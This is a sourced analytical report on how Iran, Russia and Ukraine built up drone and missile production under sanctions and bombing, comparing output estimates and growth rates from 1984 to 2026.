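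Buyers without command powers can do a lot with money, as Britain and France showed with their early orders for American aircraft. One French payment let Pratt & Whitney double the floor space of its Connecticut factory. But the two countries were buying openly, as governments, and needed Washington's consent to get the latest models.

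## Iran's drone and missile industry under sanctions

Unlike Britain and France in 1940, Iran has had to secretly buy much of what its weapons factories need, because the United States and its allies cut off most military supplies after the 1979 revolution. Iran took about nine years to get its first copied missile into production. By 2026 it could fire thousands of drones in a few weeks, and it started making more within weeks of a heavy bombing campaign.

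### From Scuds to the Shahed-136

Before the revolution, Iran relied on Western aircraft to strike distant targets. The Iran Primer, an online reference work, explains that the break with the West cut off spare parts, maintenance and pilot training. After Iraq invaded in 1980, Iran turned to ballistic missiles, which need no pilot, but it had to import the first ones. Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Milestones* (2026) dates the first shipment, eight Soviet-designed Scud-Bs from Libya, to December 1984. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, trained crews in Syria, and Iran fired its first Scud at Iraq in March 1985.

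Iran left two of the Libyan missiles unfired, and engineers later copied them, according to Iranian official media cited by Iran International. The defence ministry did the copying, although the Guard operated the missiles. North Korea supplied about 100 more Scuds in 1987. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Program*, Iran had offered to help finance North Korea's missile programme in return for technology.

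Iran then developed two lines of missiles. NTI's *Iran Missile Overview* traces the liquid-fuelled ones to Soviet and North Korean designs and the solid-fuelled ones to artillery rockets. Crews can fire a solid-fuelled missile much sooner because they do not have to fuel it first. The Mushak rocket, which Iran tested and fired at Iraq in 1988, was an early step towards solid-fuelled missiles. Iran said it had developed the Mushak alone, but the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons programmes, reports suspicions of Chinese help.

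Iran Watch gives these dates for four of the main missiles:

| Missile | Starting point | Later stage | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahab-1 (copy of the Scud-B) | First Scuds arrive, December 1984 | Production line opens, 1993 or 1994 | About 9 years |
| Shahab-3 (based on a North Korean missile) | First test, July 1998 | The Guard receives it, July 2003 | 5 years |
| Fateh-110 (solid fuel) | First successful test, May 2001 | Production plant opens, September 2002 | 16 months |
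| Sejjil (solid fuel, longer range) | First test, November 2008 | Iran says production has begun, May 2009 | 6 months |

The intervals shrink, but they are not quite comparable, because the Shahab-1's starts when Iran first had something to copy, while the others start with a test, after much of the design work was done. Several of the later dates also rest on Iranian announcements. Opening a production line did not mean that Iran was making missiles in bulk. Western intelligence sources reportedly said in December 2008 that Iran had more than tripled its operational Shahab-3s that year, to just over 100, so it probably had only a few dozen at the start of the year, nine years after the missile's first test.

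The drone programme began during the same war. By about 1984 the regular forces could no longer get parts for their warplanes, so the Guard's commanders used cheap drones to photograph the front, according to The New Arab's *How Iran launched and expanded its drone program*. The first, the Ababil, flew in 1985, according to Arab News' *How Iranian drones went into action from Yemen to Ukraine to Israel*. Its maker, the state aircraft company HESA, had a plant near Isfahan that the United States had built before the revolution, according to Baku Research Institute's *The History and Evolution of Iran's National Drone Program*.

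Iran's drone production matured in the mid- to late 1990s, according to the analyst Farzin Nadimi in The Iran Primer's *Iran's Drone Exports Worldwide*. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, a jet-powered reconnaissance drone, and later claimed to have built an exact copy. But Iran's most influential design was the far simpler Shahed-136. *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the first use of this type of drone to 2019, when the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used it against Saudi Arabia. In 2022 Iran sold Russia finished drones and a licence to make them.

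Iran's early drones were for reconnaissance, and there is little sign that anyone in the 1980s had ordered a long-range attack drone. The 34 years between the Ababil's first flight and the Shahed's appearance therefore don't measure how long Iran took to develop one.

Three state companies now make most of Iran's larger military drones: Shahed Aviation Industries, HESA and Qods Aviation. Iran Watch links Shahed to the Guard's aerospace force and places HESA and Qods under the defence ministry, but The Iran Primer describes Qods as a company run by the Guard. Private firms help to design drones and to make and buy their parts.

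### How the industry gets its parts

The Shahed-136 has a fibreglass body and a piston engine much like a small motorcycle's, as Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) describes. Iranian engineers copied the engine from a German one. Press reports usually price a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, but *Drones Like Bicycles* argues that the figure is $4,000 to $7,000.

The lower figure came from an academic in Tehran who had asked around. The higher one is the $35,000 cost of a similar American drone divided by five, because a comparable tractor costs about five times as much to make in the United States as in Iran. Neither figure is based on the drone's actual parts, and the weak Iranian currency makes both look lower in dollars. The tractor comparison is more useful for judging scale. Iran makes about 35,000 tractors and more than a million cars a year, so a few thousand drones would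 need only a small share of its factories and metal.

Electronics are harder for Iran to make domestically. An academic said that the Shahed was now made entirely in Iran, but this meant that Iranians assembled the key components, some of them probably from imported chips. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 2)*, by Nadimi, estimates that Chinese firms supply more than 60 per cent of the electronics in the Shahed family. Iran also needs foreign carbon fibre, sensors and fuel ingredients for its missiles.

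To obtain these goods, Iranian buyers put several companies between the original manufacturer and the weapons factory. Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, explains that separate firms often handle the purchase, payment and shipping. Only some sellers know where the goods are going. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has been the main hub. In 2024, 95 per cent of its direct non-oil exports to Iran were goods it had imported from elsewhere, according to Emirati figures in CSIS's *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution*. Much of this trade was presumably civilian.

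Investigators are often late to catch up with Iran's missile procurement. In 2023 American prosecutors unsealed charges over an attempt between 2005 and 2009 to buy a high-speed camera useful for missile tests. In November 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a network that it linked to hundreds of tonnes of missile-fuel ingredients since 2023.

Sanctions aimed specifically at drone makers also came late. The United States sanctioned Qods in 2013 and a parts supplier in 2017, but The Iran Primer dates the more active US campaign to October 2021, two years after the Houthis used the Shahed.

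Iran also spreads production across many sites and puts part of it underground. Leaked documents from Sahara Thunder, an Iranian defence company, allege that every drone plant has two replacement sites. Much of the missile industry is in hardened underground facilities, so satellite images show only some of the damage from air strikes. But replacement sites need their own machine tools, many of which Iran imports. CSIS finds that Chinese machines have largely replaced German ones, though many still use German or Japanese control units.

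### How many missiles and drones Iran has made

There is no public count of Iranian production, so outsiders estimate it from intelligence leaks, satellite images and the number of weapons Iran fires. *Iran's Evolving Missile and Drone Threat* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of Iran's longer-range missiles. It was written for JINSA, a Washington think tank that supports close ties with Israel. The Middle East Institute reports American and Israeli estimates made after the 2026 fighting, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* gives a Western official's figure from November.

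| Date | Estimated missiles in stock | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 2,000 able to reach Israel | Ruhe and Cicurel |
| Before the June 2025 war | About 2,500 medium-range | Ruhe and Cicurel |
| After that war | 1,000–1,500 medium-range | Ruhe and Cicurel |
| February 2026 | About 2,000 medium-range | Ruhe and Cicurel |
| After the 2026 fighting | More than 1,000 medium-range | Middle East Institute |
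| November 2026 | 1,500–2,500 ballistic missiles | Croucher |
| November 2026 | At least 1,700 ballistic missiles | The Jerusalem Post |

The November figures may include short-range missiles, so they do not show that the stock has grown since the spring. American officials also had low confidence in the estimate of 1,500 to 2,500. The size of the prewar stock is uncertain too, because the Middle East Institute's source assumed that Iran entered the 2026 war with 2,500 medium-range missiles, 500 more than Ruhe and Cicurel's figure for February of that year.

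Iran was speeding up missile production before the first of these wars. Ruhe and Cicurel write that its stockpile could have grown from about 2,000 missiles at the end of 2024 to more than 8,000 two years later, which would have required adding at least 250 missiles a month. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, cites an Israeli estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 missiles within two to three years. Starting from a stock of 2,500, that implies adding about 150 to 310 a month.

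Both figures are projections, and Israel had reason to stress them because they helped justify its attack. Actual output was probably much lower. The Western official quoted in November 2026 described 50 missiles a month as roughly half the pre-war rate, which implies that Iran was making about 100 a month before the 2026 war.

Drone output is even harder to estimate. Documents leaked from a Russian delegation's visit in November 2022 put Iran's annual capacity for the Shahed-136 at about 5,000 engines but only 500 airframes, enough to complete about 40 drones a month. Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 attack drones between 28 February and 7 April 2026, according to The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. At the 2022 rate, that many airframes would take almost nine years to build. The count covers several models, and some of the drones may have been in storage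 for years. Even so, output probably rose sharply after 2022, unless the leaked figure was too low.

Estimates of the stock vary even more. The Washington Institute puts the pre-war total in the thousands, while the newsletter Eye on China, in *Building A Drone Like Producing Nutella™*, gives about 80,000. The larger figure is hard to believe without much better evidence.

### The bombing of 2025 and 2026

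Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the war lasted 12 days. Iran fired more than 570 ballistic missiles, by Kasapoglu's count for the Hudson Institute. Counting both the missiles it fired and those Israel destroyed, Iran lost 40 to 60 per cent of its medium-range missiles. It lost an even larger share of its launchers. Israel hit 293 of about 480 and trapped another 92, often by blocking the tunnels where Iran kept them.

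By February 2026 Iran had rebuilt its stock to about 2,000 missiles, helped by large shipments of fuel ingredients from China. If all the added missiles were new, Iran made 500 to 1,000 in about seven months, or 70 to 140 a month, which is consistent with the pre-war rate of about 100 a month.

Defense Mirror's *Iran Increased its Drone Production 10 -Folds* (2026) reports an Iranian general's claim that attack drone production rose tenfold in the seven months after the June war, which would mean output doubled about every two months. The general, Alireza Sheikh, made the claim in April 2026, just after a second and much longer bombing campaign, when Iran wanted to look strong. His figure would also exaggerate the growth if he compared current output with the weeks right after the first strikes, when some plants may have been idle.

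The United States and Israel began the second campaign on 28 February 2026. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites and more than 20 drone industry sites that the two countries targeted between 2024 and 2026. They focused on parts of the supply chain that would be hard to replace, such as guidance and propulsion, and also hit universities and plants making steel, aluminium and carbon fibre.

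Officials disagreed widely about the damage. In March, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could no longer make ballistic missiles. At the end of that month, the American command in the region said it had damaged or destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's drone production facilities and machinery. News reports at the time said American intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's drone capability. The regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later told Congress that over 85 per cent of Iran's missile, drone and naval industries had been damaged or destroyed. "Damaged or destroyed" can mean anything from a hole in the roof to the loss of every machine, which may explain part of the disagreement.

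Iran restarted drone production during the ceasefire that began in April, according to American intelligence assessments (Cohen and Bertrand, *Iran Rebuilding Military Industrial Base Faster than Expected, Already Producing Drones*, 21 May 2026). One official thought Iran could fully restore its attack drone capability in as little as six months, faster than American agencies had predicted. The Washington Institute expected Iran to need six to twelve months before it could again sustain large salvos.

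Missile production took longer to recover. In September, The National cited a report that production had resumed (*Iran has resumed ballistic missile production, report says*, 2026). By November, seven months after the ceasefire, Iran was making up to 50 missiles a month, according to the Western official, although its biggest missile plants were still out of action. The Jerusalem Post describes that figure as capacity, so actual output may be lower.

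Lamson, a former CIA analyst, doubts that this is a recovery. He thinks Iran is mostly assembling missiles from parts it finished before the war, and that it may have enough parts for hundreds or even thousands of weapons. When the parts run out, output could fall again unless Iran has replaced the factories that made them.

### Drones and parts from Russia

Russia has probably sent Iran drone parts, but the evidence that it has delivered complete drones is weaker. In August 2026 NBC News obtained a European government document listing shipments of TNT, drone parts and ammunition from Russian ports across the Caspian Sea. Amoussou (2026) reports in *Russie : révélations sur des livraisons militaires à l'Iran via la Caspienne* that a Western official confirmed the document. But Raufoglu (2026) notes in *Is Putin's 'Caspian Express' A New Lifeline Between Russia And Iran?* that outsiders know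 little about what individual ships carry. The route also carries grain and other ordinary trade.

Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* says that Russia is reportedly exporting its improved version of the Shahed, the Geran, to Iran, but gives no quantities or delivery dates. According to Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia’s jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026), the Financial Times reported in September that Iran had asked Russia that year for advanced Gerans, including jet-powered models. The request does not show that Russia agreed, but it suggests that Iran, which supplied the original design, now sees the Russian versions as better than its own.

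### Whether sanctions failed

The argument that sanctions failed is based on the arsenal Iran eventually built. In 2022 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged it the largest arsenal of missiles and drones in the Middle East. Phenomenal World argues that sanctions could not stop Iran from making a weapon as cheap and simple as the Shahed. Sanctions may even have encouraged the industry, since Iran turned to drones and missiles partly because it could not get parts for its aircraft.

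The opposing argument is that sanctions greatly slowed the build-up. British car makers, with Bristol's help, delivered their first aircraft engines within 27 months, whereas Iran needed about nine years to start producing a copy of the Scud, a missile that was already decades old. China also reportedly agreed in 1993 to sell Iran M-11 missiles but apparently never delivered them, possibly because of American pressure.

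But sanctions cannot explain all of the delay. Iran was recovering from eight years of war, had little experience of making missiles, and may not have placed large orders. North Korea and China gave it considerable help. Few sanctions targeted drone makers before 2021, so they could not have done much to slow the Shahed's development. Older restrictions on aircraft parts and electronics may have done more.

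The best-supported view is that sanctions delayed Iran most when it was learning to make complicated weapons, and much less once it had a simple design and several suppliers. They probably added years to the early missile programme, though nobody can say how many. Since 2025, bombing has reduced output more clearly than sanctions did, but imported parts and existing stocks have helped Iran recover some of that output within months.

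Iran's example is only partly encouraging for anyone hoping to build an AI-directed force in secret. Front companies hid many individual purchases, and civilian factories could make almost everything the drones needed. But Iran had a state budget, its own territory and four decades to build the industry, and foreign intelligence services still found dozens of its plants.

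## Russia's production of attack drones since 2022

Russia bought a finished Iranian design, which let it skip most of the years Iran had spent learning to make drones. Russian forces first used the Shahed-136 in Ukraine in September 2022, and by April 2023 a Russian plant was assembling the drones from kits. In October 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, estimated that Russia was making about 6,000 armed long-range drones a month. Russia's versions of the Shahed, called Gerans, still depend on foreign parts, but China now supplies key components that once came from Iran.

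### The licence and the first 6,000 drones

The main factory is in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan, about 1,100 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border. Russia founded the zone in 2006 to attract Western companies, which began pulling out when the war started. According to CSIS, a Russian delegation went to Iran in November 2022, about two months after the Shahed's first use in Ukraine, to finalise a $1.75 billion contract to make the drone at Alabuga. Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024), in *Alabuga’s Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, date the deal to early 2023.

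The contract called for 6,000 drones by September 2025, in three steps. Alabuga would assemble 600 from Iranian kits, then build about 1,300 around its own airframes, and finally make about 4,000 with its own airframes and major components. Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, followed the construction in satellite images. Their dates and the delivery estimates of Albright and colleagues give this sequence:

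| Date | Stage | Months from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | First Iranian drones arrive; crews resume work on two unfinished halls | 3 before |
| November 2022 | Russia and Iran finalise the contract | 0 |
| April 2023 | Alabuga supplies its first drones, from kits | 5 |
| July 2023 | Alabuga has reportedly built about 300 drones with its own airframes | 8 |
| September 2023 | Images suggest regular production | 10 |
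| August 2024 | Total supplied passes 6,000 | 21 |

Work on the halls resumed before the contract, so Russia had probably decided to make the drone by August 2022. From then, it took eight months to make the first drone and 13 to reach regular production.

It is harder to say when Russia began making drones without Iranian parts. Alabuga's first drones were almost identical to Iran's. In 2023 a second plant, run by the state-owned company Kupol in Izhevsk, began making a version with a Chinese engine and a Russian satellite receiver, flight controller and warhead. So about a year after the deal, Russia could build a Shahed-type drone largely without Iran, but it has never been able to build one without foreign suppliers.

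Alabuga keeps its output secret, so Albright and colleagues inferred it from Ukrainian air force reports of launches. Russia had launched about 4,000 Shaheds by the end of 2023. Subtracting the 600 kits and the roughly 1,100 Shaheds Russia fired before Alabuga's first deliveries leaves about 2,300 for the nine months from April, or 256 a month. The same method gives 444 a month for January to August 2024, about twice the 226 that the contract required.

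This method counts every drone launched as new and made at Alabuga. Documents obtained by Reuters and summarised in Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* show that the Izhevsk plant made 2,000 drones in 2024. Ukrainian observers probably counted many of these as Shaheds. If so, Alabuga reached 6,000 somewhat later than August 2024, though still well ahead of schedule.

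### Redesign during production

Alabuga has tested design changes on drones it was already sending into combat, whereas American aircraft makers in the Second World War often froze their designs. In November 2023 Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin, probably to report its position and show where air defences had shot it down. A standard version of the modem was in use by early 2025, and almost every Geran carried one by that June.

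CSIS says this cycle of adaptation takes weeks rather than years. That fits the satellite-navigation antennas, which went through three Chinese designs in the first half of 2025 as Ukrainian jamming improved. It fits the modem less well, since more than a year passed between the modem's first known trial and its standard version.

Early Gerans followed a programmed route with no link to an operator. Many now carry cameras and radios that relay signals from one drone to the next, so a person in Russia can watch the video and choose a new target. In this respect, the Geran has come to rely more on human operators as it has improved, so Gerans cannot all be counted as AI-directed weapons.

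A faster drone required larger changes. Russia used an Iranian jet-powered Shahed in January 2024, then fitted a Chinese jet engine to the existing airframe to make the Geran-3. The airframe was too weak for the higher speed, so engineers designed two new ones, the Geran-4 and the missile-shaped Geran-5. Russia cut back attack drone production while it converted its production lines. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, Russia went from experimental jet drones to making 3,000 a month in about two and a half years. American plants in the 1940s took an average of 28 months to switch to a different aircraft, although that figure is measured from the start of work and the Russian one from the first trials.

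### Output of armed drones and decoys

Russia has flown decoys among its armed drones since the summer of 2024, which makes launch counts harder to interpret. ABC News' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*, an Associated Press story, dates the plan to late 2022. Some decoys contain only rags or foam, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*. The common Gerbera type is made of plywood and polystyrene, so a factory can build many decoys with the effort it takes to build one armed Geran.

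Most of the recent production figures come from HUR. In September 2025 its spokesman said that Russia could make up to 2,700 Geran-2s a month, with decoys counted separately (Diakonov, 2025, *Russia ramps up Shahed drone production to 2,700 per month*). The Geran-2 is the propeller-driven copy of the Shahed-136. In August 2026 HUR estimated output of the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 at about 3,000 a month (Aris, 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*). By 20 October it had raised its estimate for jet drones to 4,000 a month and put Geran-2 output at 2,000 (NV, 2026, *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*).

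| Period | Armed drones a month | Basis | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 2023 | 256 | Launches | – |
| January–August 2024 | 444 | Launches | 11 months |
| September 2025 | Up to 2,700 | HUR, capacity | 6 months |
| October 2026 | About 6,000 | HUR, output | 11 months |

Between the middle of the first period and October 2026, output grew by an average factor of 2.7 a year, doubling about every eight months. American military aircraft output grew by an average factor of 2.0 a year between 1940 and 1944, but a Geran is far simpler than a bomber. The growth in the third row is probably too high, because it compares the number of drones Russia launched with the most it could make. Still, *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities, Russia is building a drone empire* (Military Times, 2025) reported a roughly similar rise in long-range drone production, fivefold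 in less than a year.

Orders grew even faster than output, but the best-known comparison mixes armed drones with decoys. HUR's deputy head, Vadym Skibitskyi, said that Russia ordered about 12,000 Shahed-type drones in 2024 and more than 100,000 in 2026 (Ukrinform's *Russia increases its defense procurement for various types of Shahed drones* (2026)). The second figure includes Gerbera decoys. HUR breaks Russia's 2026 plan down into 60,000 armed drones and 50,000 decoys. If the 2024 order was all armed drones, orders for armed drones grew fivefold in two years, or by a factor of 2.2 a year, compared with 2.9 a year for the headline figures.

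The Ukrainian trade publication Defense Express used the 2026 plan to forecast that output of all long-range drones would rise from 142 a day in January to 455 a day in December, as reported in *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily* (Litnarovych, 2026). A steady rise would have reached about 400 a day in October, but HUR's October total was 10,000 a month, or about 320 a day. The January figure is also doubtful, because the plan is about 40 per cent above 2025 output, according to the same report. That implies an average of 215 a day in 2025, well above the supposed rate for January 2026.

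### Checking the autumn 2026 figures

HUR has a reason to stress Russian strength, because its government is asking allies for air-defence missiles. Ukrainian estimates also disagree. In October, UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* cited a report by the news agency RBC-Ukraine that gave a figure of 2,000 jet drones a month, half of HUR's. The report put the stock of propeller-driven attack drones at about 10,000, whereas HUR counted about 6,200 Gerans of every type.

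Launch counts offer a partial check on HUR's production figures. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), which uses Ukrainian air force data, lists 6,421 Russian long-range drones launched in November, up from 5,984 in October. About 2,809 of the November drones were jet-powered. If HUR is right about production, Russia added some 1,200 new jet drones to its reserve that month and drew down its stock of older models, making 2,000 and firing up to 3,600. The total reserve would have changed little, which is consistent with HUR giving the same reserve figure in August and October.

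The lower estimate of jet production becomes less plausible the longer these attacks continue. Russia launched more than 2,730 jet drones in September as well, up from about 530 in August. A plant making 2,000 a month would have needed existing stock to supply both months. HUR's figure for total output implies that Russia also makes about 4,000 decoys and reconnaissance drones a month, yet Owl Insight thinks few of the drones launched in November were decoys.

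Forecasts of launches have been less reliable than counts. On 16 November, Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said that Russia could launch up to 6,500 jet drones that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). Owl Insight's final count was less than half that. Koretskyi's figure is close to the total for all drone types, so he may have confused that total with the number of jet drones. However, Owl Insight mainly counts night attacks and may miss some daytime launches.

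Wreckage confirms which drone models are in use and where their parts come from, but it cannot show how many drones Russia makes. Letters painted on the airframes help analysts tell Alabuga's drones from those made in Izhevsk.

### Why production grew so quickly

Russia did not have to build its first drone factory from nothing. Builders had started the two halls at Alabuga by March 2021 for another project and had nearly finished the outside by April 2022. Each covers 38,000 square metres. The buildings that Russia added later show how much time this saved:

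| Building at Alabuga | Work begins | In use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original halls, as a drone factory | August 2022 | April–September 2023 | 8–13 months |
| Three warehouses to the north | February 2023 | June 2024 | 16 months |
| Large hall to the north-west | August 2022 | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Second hall to the north-west | November 2023 | August 2025 | 21 months |

Bermudez and colleagues used signs such as parked cars and lorries to estimate when buildings were in use, so the dates are approximate. The empty halls still probably saved Russia six months to a year. New buildings took about as long as British shadow factories had in the 1930s. By early 2026 the drone complex had grown to up to 116 buildings.

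Russia also paid heavily to save time. Iran first asked $375,000 per drone and settled for $193,000 on an order of 6,000, according to leaked documents cited in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology*. Even the lower price is several times the usual estimates of a Shahed's production cost. That order came to about $1.16 billion, so the rest of the $1.75 billion presumably paid for technology, equipment and training. State pressure may also have helped, since Skibitskyi says Russia punishes people who miss weapons production targets.

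Alabuga had difficulty finding workers. *Alabuga SEZ Foreign Outreach and Student Exploitation Report* (Faragasso and Albright, 2024) describes how it raised pay and recruited people mostly aged 16 to 22. It recruited Russians through a technical college, Alabuga Polytechnic, and foreigners, many of them African, through a programme called Alabuga Start. Many of the African women in the programme later told the Associated Press that recruiters had deceived them about the work.

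Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) describes students who attend classes in the mornings and work on the production line in the afternoons. Advertisements feature students earning 150,000 roubles (about $2,000) a month, but students who leave may owe the college for tuition and lodging. The zone as a whole added 25,000 jobs in 2025.

HUR also said that Russia planned to bring in about 12,000 North Korean workers by the end of that year and pay them roughly $2.50 an hour. Satellite images show new housing but not who lives there. Bermudez and colleagues estimate that the finished blocks could hold about 20,000 people. Alabuga avoided Willow Run's early housing shortage because it had completed eight dormitory blocks by April 2023, when it supplied its first drones.

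### Chinese parts

Chinese suppliers let the Russian plants at Izhevsk and Alabuga grow beyond what Iran could support. The Izhevsk plant, which uses Chinese engines, had a contract for more than 6,000 drones in 2025, three times its 2024 output. Between September 2023 and June 2024, 34 Chinese companies signed deals worth about $96 million with Alabuga, according to CNN's Ukrainian intelligence sources, cited in Novyny.LIVE's *Russia has significantly increased drone production*.

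Jet drones have made Russia more dependent on China. HUR says that every engine for the Geran-4 and Geran-5 comes from China, at $35,000 to $40,000 each (Aris). At 4,000 drones a month, the engines alone would cost Russia $140 million to $160 million a month. If China stopped selling them, Russia could go back to making more Geran-2s, which Ukraine has learned to shoot down cheaply.

Western parts still reach the factories despite sanctions. A Geran-3 that Ukrainian specialists took apart contained 45 foreign components, some American, German and Swiss. A newer Geran-5 had 93 foreign-made electronic parts (UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*). These are mostly commercial electronics, which are harder to stop at a border than jet engines.

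### Ukrainian strikes and the carbon-fibre plant

Distance has protected Alabuga well. By May 2026 Ukrainska Pravda knew of only three Ukrainian drone strikes there, the first in April 2024, and two of them had missed their targets. Frequent alarms still interrupt work, because staff have to evacuate. Izhevsk is about as far from the front, but Ukrainian drones hit the Kupol plant there in July 2025.

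Russia seems to expect more attacks. Kostenko (2026), in *Росія посилила захист дронових заводів в "Алабузі"*, reports that analysts had identified 23 air-defence positions around Alabuga by May 2026 and 33 by October. NV's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026) reports that builders are preparing about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops, slightly more than the area of one of the original halls. Building underground takes money and labour that could have gone into more output above ground.

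Russia is also trying to make more of its own materials. In May 2026 it approved a new line at the Alabuga-Volokno plant that could make 500 tonnes of carbon fibre a year, enough for about 28,000 airframes, according to Meduza's *Documents from Russia’s state nuclear corporation show plans to expand output* (2026). Construction appears to have begun, and the line is due to be finished in 2027.

Vivdych (2026), in *Russia’s secret drone math*, reports that the line could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent by 2029. That percentage appears to be the 28,000 extra airframes divided by Russia's estimated capacity of 36,000 Gerans a year. But that capacity is only 3,000 a month, half of HUR's October figure. More fibre would also not provide more engines. Russia would still rely on China for fibre unless the plant found another source of raw material. A Chinese state company has already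 supplied Alabuga-Volokno with 46 tonnes, enough for about 1,300 drones (The Insider's *Chinese state company secretly supplied Russia’s Rosatom with raw materials* (2026)).

### FPV drones

Russia makes small FPV drones in far larger numbers than Gerans. In June 2026 Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, told the newspaper *Kommersant* that Russian companies could supply more than 15,000 a day, as many as they had made in a month in 2023. The state news agency TASS relayed the interview. His comparison implies that production was about 500 a day in 2023 and that the daily figure rose 30-fold in roughly three years, or about 3.1-fold a year on average. But the 2026 figure is for capacity, which may differ from actual production, and Manturov was promoting his own government's record.

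An earlier claim suggests that production grew at its fastest rate at the start. In July 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said that Russia was making nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day (Savage (2024), in *Ukraine conflict*). That would be an eightfold rise in about a year. Over the next 22 months, production would have grown to 3.75 times that level, doubling every 11 to 12 months.

Russia may also have produced drones faster than it used them. In February 2024 Belousov's predecessor, Sergei Shoigu, told TASS that Russian troops were using hundreds of FPV drones a day while factories made thousands. If he was right, many drones were in storage or on their way to the front, or did not work well enough to use.

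Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in May 2026 that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones that year, along with 7.8 million warheads for various types of drone (Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026)). That would average 20,000 drones a day, a third more than the capacity Manturov claimed a month later, which would yield about 5.5 million in a full year.

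Actual output could be lower still. Aris cites an estimate that Russia made two million drones of all kinds in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Russian drone production in April 2026 was 117 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Ukranews' *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026). If output grew at that rate for the whole year, Russia would make a little over four million drones in 2026. These figures are hard to check because no one publishes a daily count of FPV launches like the one for Gerans, and counting wreckage along the front would miss drones still in storage.

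## Ukraine's growth from workshops to millions of drones a year

Ukraine spread its drone production across hundreds of companies, some of which started in kitchens and garages, while Russia concentrated its long-range drone production in a few large plants. Ukraine's output rose from a few thousand drones in 2022 to at least 4 million in 2025. Most were small FPV drones that cost a few hundred dollars each.

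### Output since 2022

The 2022 figure below is an estimate from *Building the Arsenal*, the Snake Island Institute's study of the industry's supply chains. The later figures come from Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

| Year | Drones of all kinds | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | 800,000 | 160–270 | Under 2 months |
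| 2024 | 2.2 million | 2.75 | 8 months |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 1.8 | 14 months |

The multiplier for 2023 is very large because Ukraine had made so few drones the year before. It had imported about 530,000, according to customs data that Snake Island Institute cites, nearly all of them Chinese. The army's supply of drones therefore grew much less than domestic production did. From 2023 to 2025 Ukrainian output grew fivefold, more slowly than American military aircraft production, which grew almost eightfold from 1940 to 1942.

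The 3,000 to 5,000 drones reported for 2022 were probably of all kinds, though some accounts, including Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026), describe them as FPVs. Defense One's *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* (2026) reports that NATO's deputy military commander, Johnny Stringer, put that year's figure at 5,000 "various" drones. FPV attacks had also barely begun, and Euromaidan Press (2024) dates the first to July 2022.

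The economists Koziuk and Sologoub (2026) give lower figures in *A peek into game-changing drone industry of Ukraine*: barely a thousand drones in 2022, 1.7 to 2.2 million in 2024 and 3 million in 2025. Their 2025 figure matches the defence ministry's figure for FPV drones alone, so they may have left out other types.

The value of drone sales grew far more slowly than the number of drones. *Game of drones*, a study by the Polish research institute OSW, puts the industry's sales at 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022, 23.6 billion in 2023 and 42.9 billion in 2024. Sales therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 and then 1.8, before allowing for inflation. The official category includes other aircraft and may miss many small workshops, but much of the difference must come from the shift to very cheap drones.

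### The figures for 2026

Officials and soldiers have given several figures for 2026, and they measure different things:

| Date | Speaker | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Serhiy Boev, deputy defence minister | 7 million | Planned output, all military drones |
| January 2026 | National Security and Defense Council | More than 8 million a year | Capacity, FPV drones only |
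| June 2026 | President Volodymyr Zelensky | About 10 million | Forecast for the year, all kinds |
| July 2026 | Zelensky | 10 million a year | Current rate, all kinds |
| July 2026 | Travis Metz, a Pentagon official | 6–7 million | Forecast for the year, FPV drones only |
| November 2026 | Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former MP | 8–9 million | Estimate for the year, FPV drones only |

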